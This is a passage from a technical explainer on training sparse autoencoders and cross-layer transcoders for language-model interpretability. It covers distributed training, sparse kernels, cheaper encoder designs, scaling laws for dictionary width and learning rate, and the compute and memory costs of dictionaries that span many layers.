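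The limit can't work exactly this way at OpenAI's scale. With 32 active latents and 512 slices, the average share is a sixteenth of a latent per token, so a limit of twice the average would be less than one latent. The limit presumably applies to a whole batch, as capacity factors do in the language models the term comes from. A slice would then lose candidates only if its 32,768 latents together were active more than twice as often as average, which should be rare if frequent latents are scattered across the slices. Gao and colleagues don't report how often it happened. They add that further savings are possible but would require changes to NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs.

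*Spark Transformer* (2025), which applies a similar rule inside a language model, describes two alternatives that need less communication. Each of m devices can keep its own k/m largest values, which requires no communication but can select different entries from the k largest overall. Or the devices can exchange only the mean and variance of their values and use them to estimate a common threshold. The number selected is then approximate, but it doesn't depend on how the values are divided among devices.

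### Why OpenAI used such large batches

Earlier SAE work typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per batch. OpenAI used 131,072, at least 32 times as many. Gao and colleagues say large batches are very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training.

A rough calculation for one GPU in the 512-way set-up shows why large batches help. Adam updates all 805 million parameters on the GPU after every batch, whatever its size. For each parameter it reads four numbers and writes three, which adds up to about 22 GB of memory traffic and takes an H100 around 7 milliseconds. At 40% of peak speed, running the GPU's slice of the encoder on 4,096 tokens would take about 8 milliseconds, nearly the same as the update. On 131,072 tokens, OpenAI's batch size, the encoder takes about 270 milliseconds, so the update is a small share of the time. Copies of the dictionary also exchange gradients once per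 batch, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. The 40 billion training tokens make about 305,000 batches of that larger size, compared with 9.8 million batches of 4,096.

Large batches can also slow learning, because the dictionary gets fewer updates from the same data. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that batch size made little difference to the final error if they adjusted the other settings and trained until the dictionary stopped improving, but a substantial difference if they trained with a fixed amount of compute. The fixed-compute result is the relevant one for the GPT-4 dictionary, since training it until it stopped improving would have taken OpenAI too much compute. The large batch used the hardware more efficiently but may have made the dictionary somewhat worse.

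Even with a batch this large, the average latent is active only once every four batches, because only 32 of the 16.8 million latents are active per token. A dictionary of 131,072 latents, also with 32 active per token, would reach that rate with a batch of only 1,024 tokens. This may be one reason such large batches are acceptable for very wide dictionaries.

Smaller projects still use smaller batches. *Your LLM, Your Style* trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on a single GPU with batches of 2,048 tokens. With only one GPU, there is no communication between GPUs for a larger batch to spread over more tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with batches of 32,000 tokens, split among eight processes that each handled 4,000.

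### Skipping the inactive latents

OpenAI's other large saving came from sparse kernels. A *kernel* is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, and a sparse kernel leaves out the parts of a matrix multiplication that involve zeros. With only k latents active, five of the six matrix products in dense training become much cheaper:

| Product | Result | Dense FLOP per token | Sparse FLOP per token |
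|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder step | The value of every latent | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder step | The reconstruction | 2nd | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the directions | 2nd | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | Effect of each latent on the loss | 2nd | 2kd |
| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder templates | 2nd | 2kd |
| Gradient of b_pre | Changes to the shared offset | 2nd | 2nd/B |

The encoder step has to stay dense because TopK needs every latent's value, but the decoder step needs only the directions of the k active latents. Inactive latents have zero gradients, so the next three products also need only those k latents.

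The offset b_pre is the same for every token, so its gradient is a sum over the batch. The program first adds up the latents' gradients across all tokens, then multiplies the total by the encoder weights once, rather than once per token.

Dividing the dense total by the sparse one gives the saving:

$$\frac{12nd}{2nd + 8kd + 2nd/B} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/n + 1/B}$$

The saving approaches 6 as the active share k/n approaches zero and the batch grows. For the GPT-4 dictionary with k = 32, it is within 0.01% of 6. It is still 5.9 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with k = 64 and batches of 4,096, so in terms of arithmetic, sparse kernels are worthwhile even without a giant dictionary.

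The saving in time is harder to achieve. A dense multiplication fetches each weight once and reuses it for many tokens, which suits a GPU. A sparse one may fetch a latent's direction again for each token that activates the latent, so memory speed can become the limit. OpenAI's kernels reduce this problem by storing the decoder matrix transposed, so each direction occupies one continuous stretch of memory. Other kernels combine several small operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory.

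Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales, but they give no timings. Arithmetic alone can't explain a tenfold difference, so part of it must come from memory use, communication or poor use of the hardware.

If OpenAI's run had achieved the full sixfold saving at 40% of an H100's peak speed, it would have taken 512 GPUs about 23 hours, compared with almost six days for dense training. These times exclude communication between GPUs and running GPT-4. A tenfold slowdown would turn the 23 hours into more than nine days, a serious obstacle for a team that needs several runs to find the right settings.

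ByteDance published more detailed timings two years later. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a dictionary that covers all the layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, and measured each improvement on 128 GPUs:

| Method | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both divided by latent | 1.025 s | 1.0× |
| Decoder divided by coordinate, still multiplying zeros | 0.552 s | 1.9× |
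| The same, fetching only active latents | 0.436 s | 2.4× |
| The same, with fetching and adding in one kernel | 0.355 s | 2.9× |

In the second row, each GPU holds a few coordinates of every latent's direction instead of all the coordinates for a few latents. Once the GPUs have exchanged the active latents, each can fully compute its own coordinates of the reconstruction, so they no longer need an all-reduce to sum partial reconstructions. This layout nearly halved the time without skipping any zeros. An ordinary SAE may not speed up by the same proportion, because its decoder is far smaller than a multi-layer dictionary's.

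TopK makes sparse kernels easier to write because the number of active latents is fixed. With JumpReLU, that number varies from token to token and is often much higher early in training. Zhuo and colleagues note that existing software for JumpReLU dictionaries starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once few enough latents are active.

Further improvements to OpenAI's published kernels have brought smaller gains. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) moved the reconstruction-error calculation into the decoder kernel, which cut the time per step from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds, or 5.3%, with the same peak memory. That test used 65,536 latents and batches of only 64 tokens. An H100 would need only about 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic in such a batch, even if it were done densely, so most of each step was spent on something else. The gain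 for large batches could therefore be quite different.

### Making the encoder cheaper

The other five products take almost no compute, so the encoder step accounts for most of the remaining compute. Several later designs are meant to reduce its compute, its memory use or both.

A Switch SAE replaces one wide dictionary with many narrower ones, called *experts*. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea from language models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A small *router* selects one expert for each activation, and only that expert's encoder runs. With N experts, the encoder does roughly 1/N of the arithmetic and produces 1/N as many values. An extra term in the loss penalizes uneven use of the experts.

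On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. But they needed more latents to do so, and therefore more memory for weights, partly because a concept that occurs in tokens sent to different experts needs a latent in each. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs.

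Using experts also reduced reconstruction quality more for some activations than for others. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK SAE of the same width. On the feed-forward output of an early GPT-2 layer, the Switch SAE's reconstruction preserved 70% of the model's performance, compared with 89% for TopK.

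Mudide and colleagues report cutting FLOP per activation by up to 128 times, using 128 experts with 192 latents each. That figure leaves out the router, which is small compared with the whole dictionary but not with a single expert. Their formula gives a 96-fold reduction with the router included.

They expect the largest benefit on big clusters, where each GPU could hold one expert. A token's active latents would then all be on one GPU, so TopK wouldn't need an all-gather. However, the cluster would have to send each activation to the right GPU, and the other experts would have to wait for the slowest one. The comparison counts arithmetic rather than time, so it doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving would remain on 512 GPUs.

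*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which keeps a single dictionary but computes its latents from shared parts. The encoder calculates two short lists of values and combines every entry in one with every entry in the other. A latent can be active only if both its parts are positive, and its value is the square root of their product. Two lists of four produce 16 latents from eight dot products instead of 16, which halves the encoder's main computation.

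On two small language models, this cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. If the encoder accounts for nearly all training compute, a 40% reduction would make training up to 1.7 times faster. The method still computes a value for every latent before applying TopK, so it doesn't by itself reduce the memory those values occupy. Kurochkin and colleagues tested it with up to 65,536 latents. They present the latents' better interpretability scores as the main benefit and the compute saving as a side benefit.

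A more drastic approach is to store fewer values for each direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each latent to a few randomly chosen coordinates of the activation. With seven of the 2,048 coordinates in Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder has 293 times fewer learned values, and the encoder reuses those values. The dictionary retained 84% of an ordinary SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions. That loss is large for a method meant to describe the model accurately, and there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with any seven coordinates of the residual stream. The saving could still matter for dictionaries otherwise too large to store.

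Lower precision is simpler and more common. *Beyond Token Scale* stores activations in the two-byte bfloat16 format but keeps the dictionary's parameters and Adam's running averages at four bytes, because rounding the weights too coarsely can erase small updates. Two-byte activations save disk space and halve the traffic from the host to the chips. The paper reports no speed comparison, and measurements of the gains from training SAEs at lower precision are much harder to find than measurements of reconstruction quality.

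## How are dictionary size, training length and learning rate chosen?

A lab can train a small dictionary dozens of times to find good settings, but it may have enough compute for only one run at full width. It therefore measures how the best settings change with size across many small dictionaries and extrapolates to the large run. Language-model engineers have worked this way since about 2020 and call the fitted trends *scaling laws*. Most are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor.

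### Anthropic's laws for Claude 3 Sonnet

With the same compute, one can train a wide dictionary briefly or a narrower one for longer. In April 2024, Anthropic described how it chose dictionary size and training length, using SAEs trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. The team varied both, kept the learning rate and batch size fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

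The loss was the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty with coefficient λ = 5. Researchers can't use a scaling law to choose λ, because losses computed with different values of λ aren't comparable. With 131,072 latents on the four-layer model, λ = 2 left 82 latents active per token and a normalised error of 0.10, while λ = 10 left 9 active and an error of 0.25. (An error of 1 usually means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation.) Anthropic picked the λ that gave the most useful latents for later analysis.

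Templeton and colleagues used the same approach for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps both rose as power laws, with the number of latents rising somewhat faster. The team then tried different learning rates at several points along this trend, found that the best rate fell as compute grew, and extrapolated. For the dictionary of 34 million latents, they used these laws to set the number of steps and choose a narrow range of learning rates to test, then picked the rate with the lowest loss. The paper describes the trends in words and leaves the units off some plots because the model is proprietary, so other groups can't easily reuse the results.

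The loss is of limited use in choosing between a wider dictionary and a longer training run. Anthropic reports cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the loss's error and penalty terms by less than 1% but cut L0, the average number of latents active per token, by 30%.

Extrapolation can also miss problems that appear only at large widths, such as the high share of dead latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

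In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic still uses scaling laws to set the learning rate and number of steps, with a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the 2024 default. The batch size rose from 2,048 or 4,096 tokens to 32,768. The team believes all three batch sizes are below the *critical batch size*, beyond which a larger batch no longer proportionally reduces the number of steps needed.

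### OpenAI's two targets

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also measured the lowest error for a given amount of compute and again found a power law, although the smallest dictionaries didn't fit it. But they call this target "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Minimising prediction loss makes sense for a language model because its purpose is to make predictions. An SAE is useful for its latents, and nobody needs its reconstructions because the original activations are already available.

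Comparing errors between widths is also unfair, because a wider dictionary has more ways to describe each activation. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The wider dictionary can therefore encode more information about the activation even if its latents are no more meaningful.

Their alternative is to train each dictionary to convergence, the point where its error almost stops falling. This shows the best reconstruction the method can reach at that width if compute doesn't matter. In practice, they would ideally train for some length between the two targets. Training to convergence doesn't determine the width, which a laboratory still has to choose based on its budget or the rarity of the concepts it wants to find.

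### Rules for the learning rate and the number of tokens

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too high keeps training from converging, and one that is too low wastes compute. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converges falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget.

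The number of tokens needed to converge grew as about n^0.65 on GPT-4 and n^0.6 on GPT-2 small. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so on GPT-4 it grows as n^1.65:

| Quantity | 16 times wider | 128 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | ÷ 4 | ÷ 11 |
| Tokens to convergence | × 6 | × 23 |
| Compute | × 97 | × 3,000 |
| Times an average latent activates in training | × 0.38 | × 0.18 |

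The last column covers the step from 131,072 latents to OpenAI's 16.8 million. The exponents are rough, because the team tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate. With the GPT-2 exponent, a 16-fold widening would take 84 times the compute instead of 97.

The last row of the table shows why the token rule can't hold indefinitely. If tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, the average latent eventually gets almost no examples to train on. Anthropic's results on rare concepts suggested a stricter requirement, that data should grow in proportion to width. Both can be right if average error is a poor measure of how well rare concepts are learned. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to that error, so the error could level off before the concept's latent is well trained.

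OpenAI lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so Gao and colleagues left it out of the series used for the convergence law. They also tracked whether single latents could predict known properties of a text, such as its language. In this dictionary, latents that could do so began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. A run that stopped at 10 billion tokens would have missed most of them.

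### Keeping a large run stable

Using a scaling law also means assuming that the large run will behave like the small ones. Gao and colleagues needed no gradient clipping on GPT-2 small, but on GPT-4 their dictionaries became unstable or diverged at higher learning rates without it. *Clipping* shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, so one unusual batch can't move the weights too far. It substantially affected the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute but not the error at convergence, perhaps because the best learning rates for training to convergence are lower and therefore safer anyway.

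Anthropic also clips gradients, to a length of 1, and suspected that better starting weights might make this unnecessary. In its 2024 recipe, the error at the start of training grew with the width of the dictionary. A short calculation shows how serious this can become. Suppose each latent starts with a random direction of length c and the encoder is the decoder's transpose. ReLU keeps about half the latents, and their contributions add up to roughly

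$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n c^2}{2d}\,x$$

Anthropic called c = 0.1 likely reasonable in most cases. With that value and an assumed activation size of 4,096, the initial reconstruction is 0.16 times as long as the activation for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and 41 times as long for one of 34 million. The 2025 recipe removes this growth by multiplying the encoder's starting weights by d/n.

The optimiser needed a change too. Adam divides a running average of each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the step depends little on whether gradients are large or small:

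$$\text{step} = \text{learning rate} \times \frac{\text{average gradient}}{\text{typical size} + \varepsilon}$$

Adam's constant ε prevents division by zero and usually defaults to 10⁻⁸. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI average gradients over batches of 131,072 tokens. A latent in a very wide dictionary may be active on only one of those tokens, so its average gradient is tiny. If the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁹, the default ε reduces the step to 9% of its intended size. Gao and colleagues used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of their experiments, which would reduce the step only to 62%, and they used even smaller values for some of the largest runs. Once ε was small enough, tuning it further brought little benefit.

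OpenAI's smoothed copy of the weights also helped by allowing slightly higher learning rates. At each step, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. This evens out some of the fluctuation that a high learning rate causes. The copy is usually worse than the current weights early in training, so in the fixed-compute experiments the team used whichever version had the lower error.

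### A law for width and sparsity together

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the error at convergence for different widths n and numbers of active latents k on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The other term is a floor that doesn't depend on width at all. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20, which gives:

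| Latents | Part that width can reduce, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Increasing the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million lowers the predicted error from about 0.42 to 0.30 and takes 3,000 times the compute. The actual GPT-4 dictionary presumably had an error somewhat above 0.30, since its training stopped before convergence. Each doubling of the dictionary size removes about 11% of the reducible error, so halving the reducible error takes a dictionary about 70 times wider.

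Activating more latents per token lowers the error much more efficiently than widening the dictionary. At 16.8 million latents, raising k from 32 to 128 helps more than making the dictionary 64 times wider. However, it makes each token's description four times as long, and the formula holds only while k is small compared with the activation size. When k is larger, reconstruction becomes trivial. This is another reason not to treat low error as the goal, and whether low error leads to better understanding is a separate question.

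### What the floor may mean

The floor surprised OpenAI's team because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly. But the formulas fitted the data substantially worse without one.

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves very slowly as the dictionary widens. To test this, they trained dictionaries on 768-dimensional random noise, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with dictionary width n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for the real activations. Making the dictionary 16 times wider would halve the error on the real activations but lower it by only about 10% on the noise. Halving the error on the noise would take a dictionary 34 million times wider, so no experiment could distinguish this slow decline from a fixed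 floor. The team says it doesn't fully understand the floor, and the noise experiment shows only that this explanation is possible.

Curved structure could have a similar effect. A combination of a few fixed directions always lies in a flat space, so it leaves an error wherever the activations bend. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted OpenAI's formula, mostly without the floor, to each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries. They compared the results with estimates of the *intrinsic dimension* of each layer's activations, which is the number of directions in which an activation can vary locally, and their *curvature*, which is how quickly the set of activations bends away from a flat surface.

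Width helped much more at some layers than at others. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the width exponent between layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than any smooth function of depth did. Because the exponent varies between layers, a law fitted at one layer may not hold at another. OpenAI fitted its law at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The benefit of width was near a peak at the same depth in the Gemma models, so OpenAI's exponent may overstate the benefit at middle layers.

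These properties tend to rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets where the properties varied independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as width increased, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat datasets almost perfectly.

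The Gemma evidence is weaker than the high percentages make it look. Most layers have only two widths, too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline, and just six layers allowed an estimate of the floor. DeepMind also didn't train every dictionary to convergence. It used twice as many tokens for a dictionary of 131,072 latents as for one of 16,384, while OpenAI's rule would require nearly four times as many. Insufficient training could therefore partly explain why the benefit from width looks small.

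Koriagin and colleagues found a similar floor in their study of reused activations. They fitted a law to all 96 of their main runs on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32 active latents per token on average:

$$\text{explained variance} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477}$$

The constants reproduce the paper's measurements if n is in thousands of latents and T in millions of tokens. T is an effective count, in which each repeat of an activation counts for less than the one before. Repeats lose value faster in the wider dictionary, on a scale of about 8 passes for 128,000 latents compared with 24 for 16,000.

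This law predicts that 24% of the variance would remain unexplained even with unlimited latents and data, not far from the 20% that OpenAI's law predicts for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. The laws differ in how quickly the error approaches its floor as the dictionary grows. With 16.8 million latents and ample data, the Llama law predicts an error within half a percentage point of its floor, while OpenAI's predicts one 10 points above its floor. Different subject models might explain some of this difference, but the Llama runs covered only an eightfold range of widths and used one random seed each. Over such a short range, a steep curve with a high floor can be hard to distinguish from a shallow curve with a low one.

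In their tests on held-out runs, a law fitted to dictionaries of up to 64,000 latents predicted the error at 128,000 well when the wider dictionary had enough training, and less accurately when it didn't. Large laboratories often face the second case. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, for example, was wider than the dictionaries used to fit its scaling law and undertrained by that law's standard.

### When features form curved families

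These laws all predict error, but laboratories add latents in the hope of finding more concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how error could keep falling as a dictionary grows, even if the added latents capture few new concepts.

Training can be modeled as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. If each feature is either present or absent, it needs only one latent, so the best dictionary of n latents covers the n most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the error falls as n^−α. This model matches Anthropic's finding that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

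Some features may instead form a *manifold*, a continuous family such as the points on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, one for each arc, but more latents make the arcs shorter and the reconstruction more accurate. If one latent is active at a time, doubling the number of evenly spaced directions cuts the largest squared error to about a quarter. Families with more dimensions can take up far more latents. In a ten-dimensional family, halving the spacing in every dimension requires about 1,000 times as many.

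Suppose that the error on each feature falls as m^−β when it has m latents. If β is greater than α, extra latents soon stop helping on common features, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, n. If β is smaller than α, splitting common features among more latents reduces error more than learning rare features does, so the number found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 16 times wider would find about 7.6 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

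The error curve wouldn't show the problem, because error falls as a power law in both cases, with exponent α in the healthy case and β in the other. Anthropic's test with named concepts doesn't rule it out either. In this model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as n^−(1+α) in the healthy case and n^−(1+β) in the other, and each rate is close to the one-in-n rule that Anthropic observed if its α or β is small.

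Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave this way. Nobody knows the frequencies of features in a language model or the shapes of its manifolds, so neither exponent is known. The model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, which superposition contradicts. Their experiments with artificial data are somewhat encouraging. When every point was the same distance from the centre, SAEs kept using more latents, into the thousands, to divide up some spheres. When the distance also varied, as it would if features varied in strength, they stopped benefiting from extra latents early. If real features do vary in strength, curved families may take up only a modest share of a large dictionary.

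## What changes when one dictionary covers many layers?

A dictionary for one layer can show which concepts the subject model represents there. To learn how the model arrived at them, a researcher has to connect the latents of one layer to those of the next, which is hard when every layer has its own SAE. If a concept stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten SAEs each learn a latent for it, and nothing in their training links those latents.

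*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical case to show how separate SAEs duplicate latents across layers. Two concepts persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents (5 + 5 + 3), and most arrows in a causal diagram would run from a latent to its copy in the next layer. A dictionary shared by all five layers would need three latents.

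The Anthropic team also suspected that models build some concepts across several layers. Neighbouring layers add to the same residual stream, so two of them can work almost in parallel, each contributing part of a concept. An SAE trained on either layer's output would capture only that layer's part.

### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on several layers at once. Let x^l be the activation at layer l. The crosscoder computes one set of latents from all L layers and reconstructs every layer from it:

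$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

Each latent has a single value per token but a separate direction for each layer. The loss is the sum of all layers' reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's value by the summed lengths of its directions.

Giving each latent a separate direction at each layer makes a crosscoder large, but it seems to be necessary. In a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually. Their directions also changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the latents stayed strong.

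Training a crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute as training L separate SAEs, one per layer, with F latents each, although the SAEs have L times as many latents. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute of the SAEs to reach the same training loss. But for the same reconstruction error, it described the whole model's activity with far fewer active latents, because a concept that persists across layers activates a separate SAE latent at each one. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, but found no window size that kept most of the benefit with much less compute.

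In this basic design, a latent can use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one, which doesn't help explain how the early layer computed its activations. A *weakly causal* crosscoder prevents this by having each latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones.

### Cross-layer transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe activations. A transcoder describes a computation, since it predicts an MLP's output from its input and can therefore take the MLP's place. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) adds the causal rule, so each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

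$$z^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,z^{l'}$$

Here x^l is the residual stream at layer l, ŷ^l is the prediction of that layer's MLP output, and the matrix W_dec^{l'→l} holds the directions that latents at layer l' write to layer l. The loss is the squared error summed over all layers, plus a tanh sparsity penalty.

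To trace a computation, the researchers replace the MLPs with the CLT on one prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear, so they can calculate it exactly and draw an *attribution graph* of the active latents and their influences. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from five organisations, describes such a graph for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas become active first and lead to latents that promote the answer "Austin", while other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin.

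### The cost grows with the square of the depth

In a model with L layers, latents at the first layer write to L layers, those at the second to L − 1, and so on down to one. The number of decoder matrices is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

Separate transcoders need only L decoder matrices. Both designs need L encoder matrices, so with the same number of latents per layer, a CLT has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters:

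| Subject model | Layers | Decoder matrices, separate transcoders | Decoder matrices, CLT | Increase in total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 26 | 351 | 7.3× |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 36 | 666 | 9.8× |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 42 | 903 | 11.3× |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 62 | 1,953 | 16.3× |

Dense training compute rises by about the same factor.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for two open models, assuming that training runs at 50% of an H100's peak speed. The parameter and memory figures below follow from the matrix shapes, at 16 bytes per parameter:

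| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Parameters | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| Training memory | 1.1 TB | 6.5 TB |
| Training FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 |

Both of the paper's compute figures are within about 5% of an estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. At €2 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost roughly €400 and €7,700. Memory is the greater obstacle, because the 5-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 9B would fill the memory of about 80 H100s. It has nearly as many parameters as OpenAI's 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary is estimated to have.

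### Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. The Haiku CLTs had between 300,000 and 30 million features across all layers, and the largest run used about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's depth or activation size. If Haiku had the same shape as Gemma 2 9B, the largest dictionary would have 2.4 trillion parameters and take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train densely, about three-quarters of GPT-3's training compute. The true figures could be much higher or lower.

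The team made training possible mostly by adding hardware. It divided the latents among accelerators and gave each one a fixed amount of memory for parameters, so a larger dictionary used more accelerators. Each accelerator does the same amount of arithmetic as it would for separate transcoders, but in a model with L layers it has to send L times as much data, because its latents contribute to every layer's reconstruction. For a batch of 4,096 tokens on Gemma 2 9B, the partial reconstructions that the accelerators add together would grow from 59 MB to 2.5 GB. The paper therefore advises engineers to spend more time on network operations than they would for ordinary transcoders.

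Anthropic didn't use sparse kernels, programs that skip multiplications by zero, although Ameisen and colleagues calculate that they could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to L/2. However, sparse kernels would leave out the updates that the approximate gradient for JumpReLU thresholds makes to some inactive latents. The team thought this might not matter but hadn't tested it.

Even without that saving, CLTs did as well as separate transcoders trained with the same compute on some measures and better on others. Each CLT latent takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer latents for the same performance. When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, using only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Attribution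 graphs for real prompts rely on the added-back errors to reproduce the output exactly, and those errors are unexplained.

### Gemma Scope 2

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind had to handle computation and memory separately. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 26-layer model, 351 of the 377 matrices are in the decoder, and sparse kernels remove nearly all of their arithmetic. The remaining computation is mostly in the encoders, one per layer, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

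Sparse kernels don't shrink the decoder, so the team split its weights across many devices and used as little data parallelism as possible.

Each device selects an equal share of the active latents from its own slice, which removes most of the communication that TopK normally requires. This also fixes the size of every array in advance, which suits TPUs. The team avoided a similar quota for each layer because some layers need many more active latents than others.

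It is unclear how much of the released suite benefited from sparse kernels. The technical paper's introduction presents them as part of how the team made multi-layer training feasible. An appendix says the team typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and sparse kernels, then converted them to JumpReLU, but it also describes BatchTopK as an experiment and says that only JumpReLU SAEs were released.

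The other saving came from reusing dictionaries that DeepMind had already trained. Its single-layer SAEs used the Matryoshka method, which tends to put the most important latents first, so the team could build a multi-layer dictionary from the first latents of each. Simply joining them together produced many duplicates. The team therefore worked upwards from the earliest layer:

1. It chose latents from the start of that layer's dictionary.
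2. For each one, it found the latents in later dictionaries whose encoder templates best matched the chosen latent's direction, and crossed them off.
3. It moved to the next layer and chose from the latents that remained.

A dictionary assembled this way starts with too many active latents because it combines those of all its parts. Training therefore begins with a high L0 target and lowers it over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. DeepMind concludes that single-layer latents are good approximations of the latents a multi-layer dictionary needs. The similarity could also mean that training settled near its starting point, and the paper doesn't include a comparison with a random start that would distinguish the two explanations.

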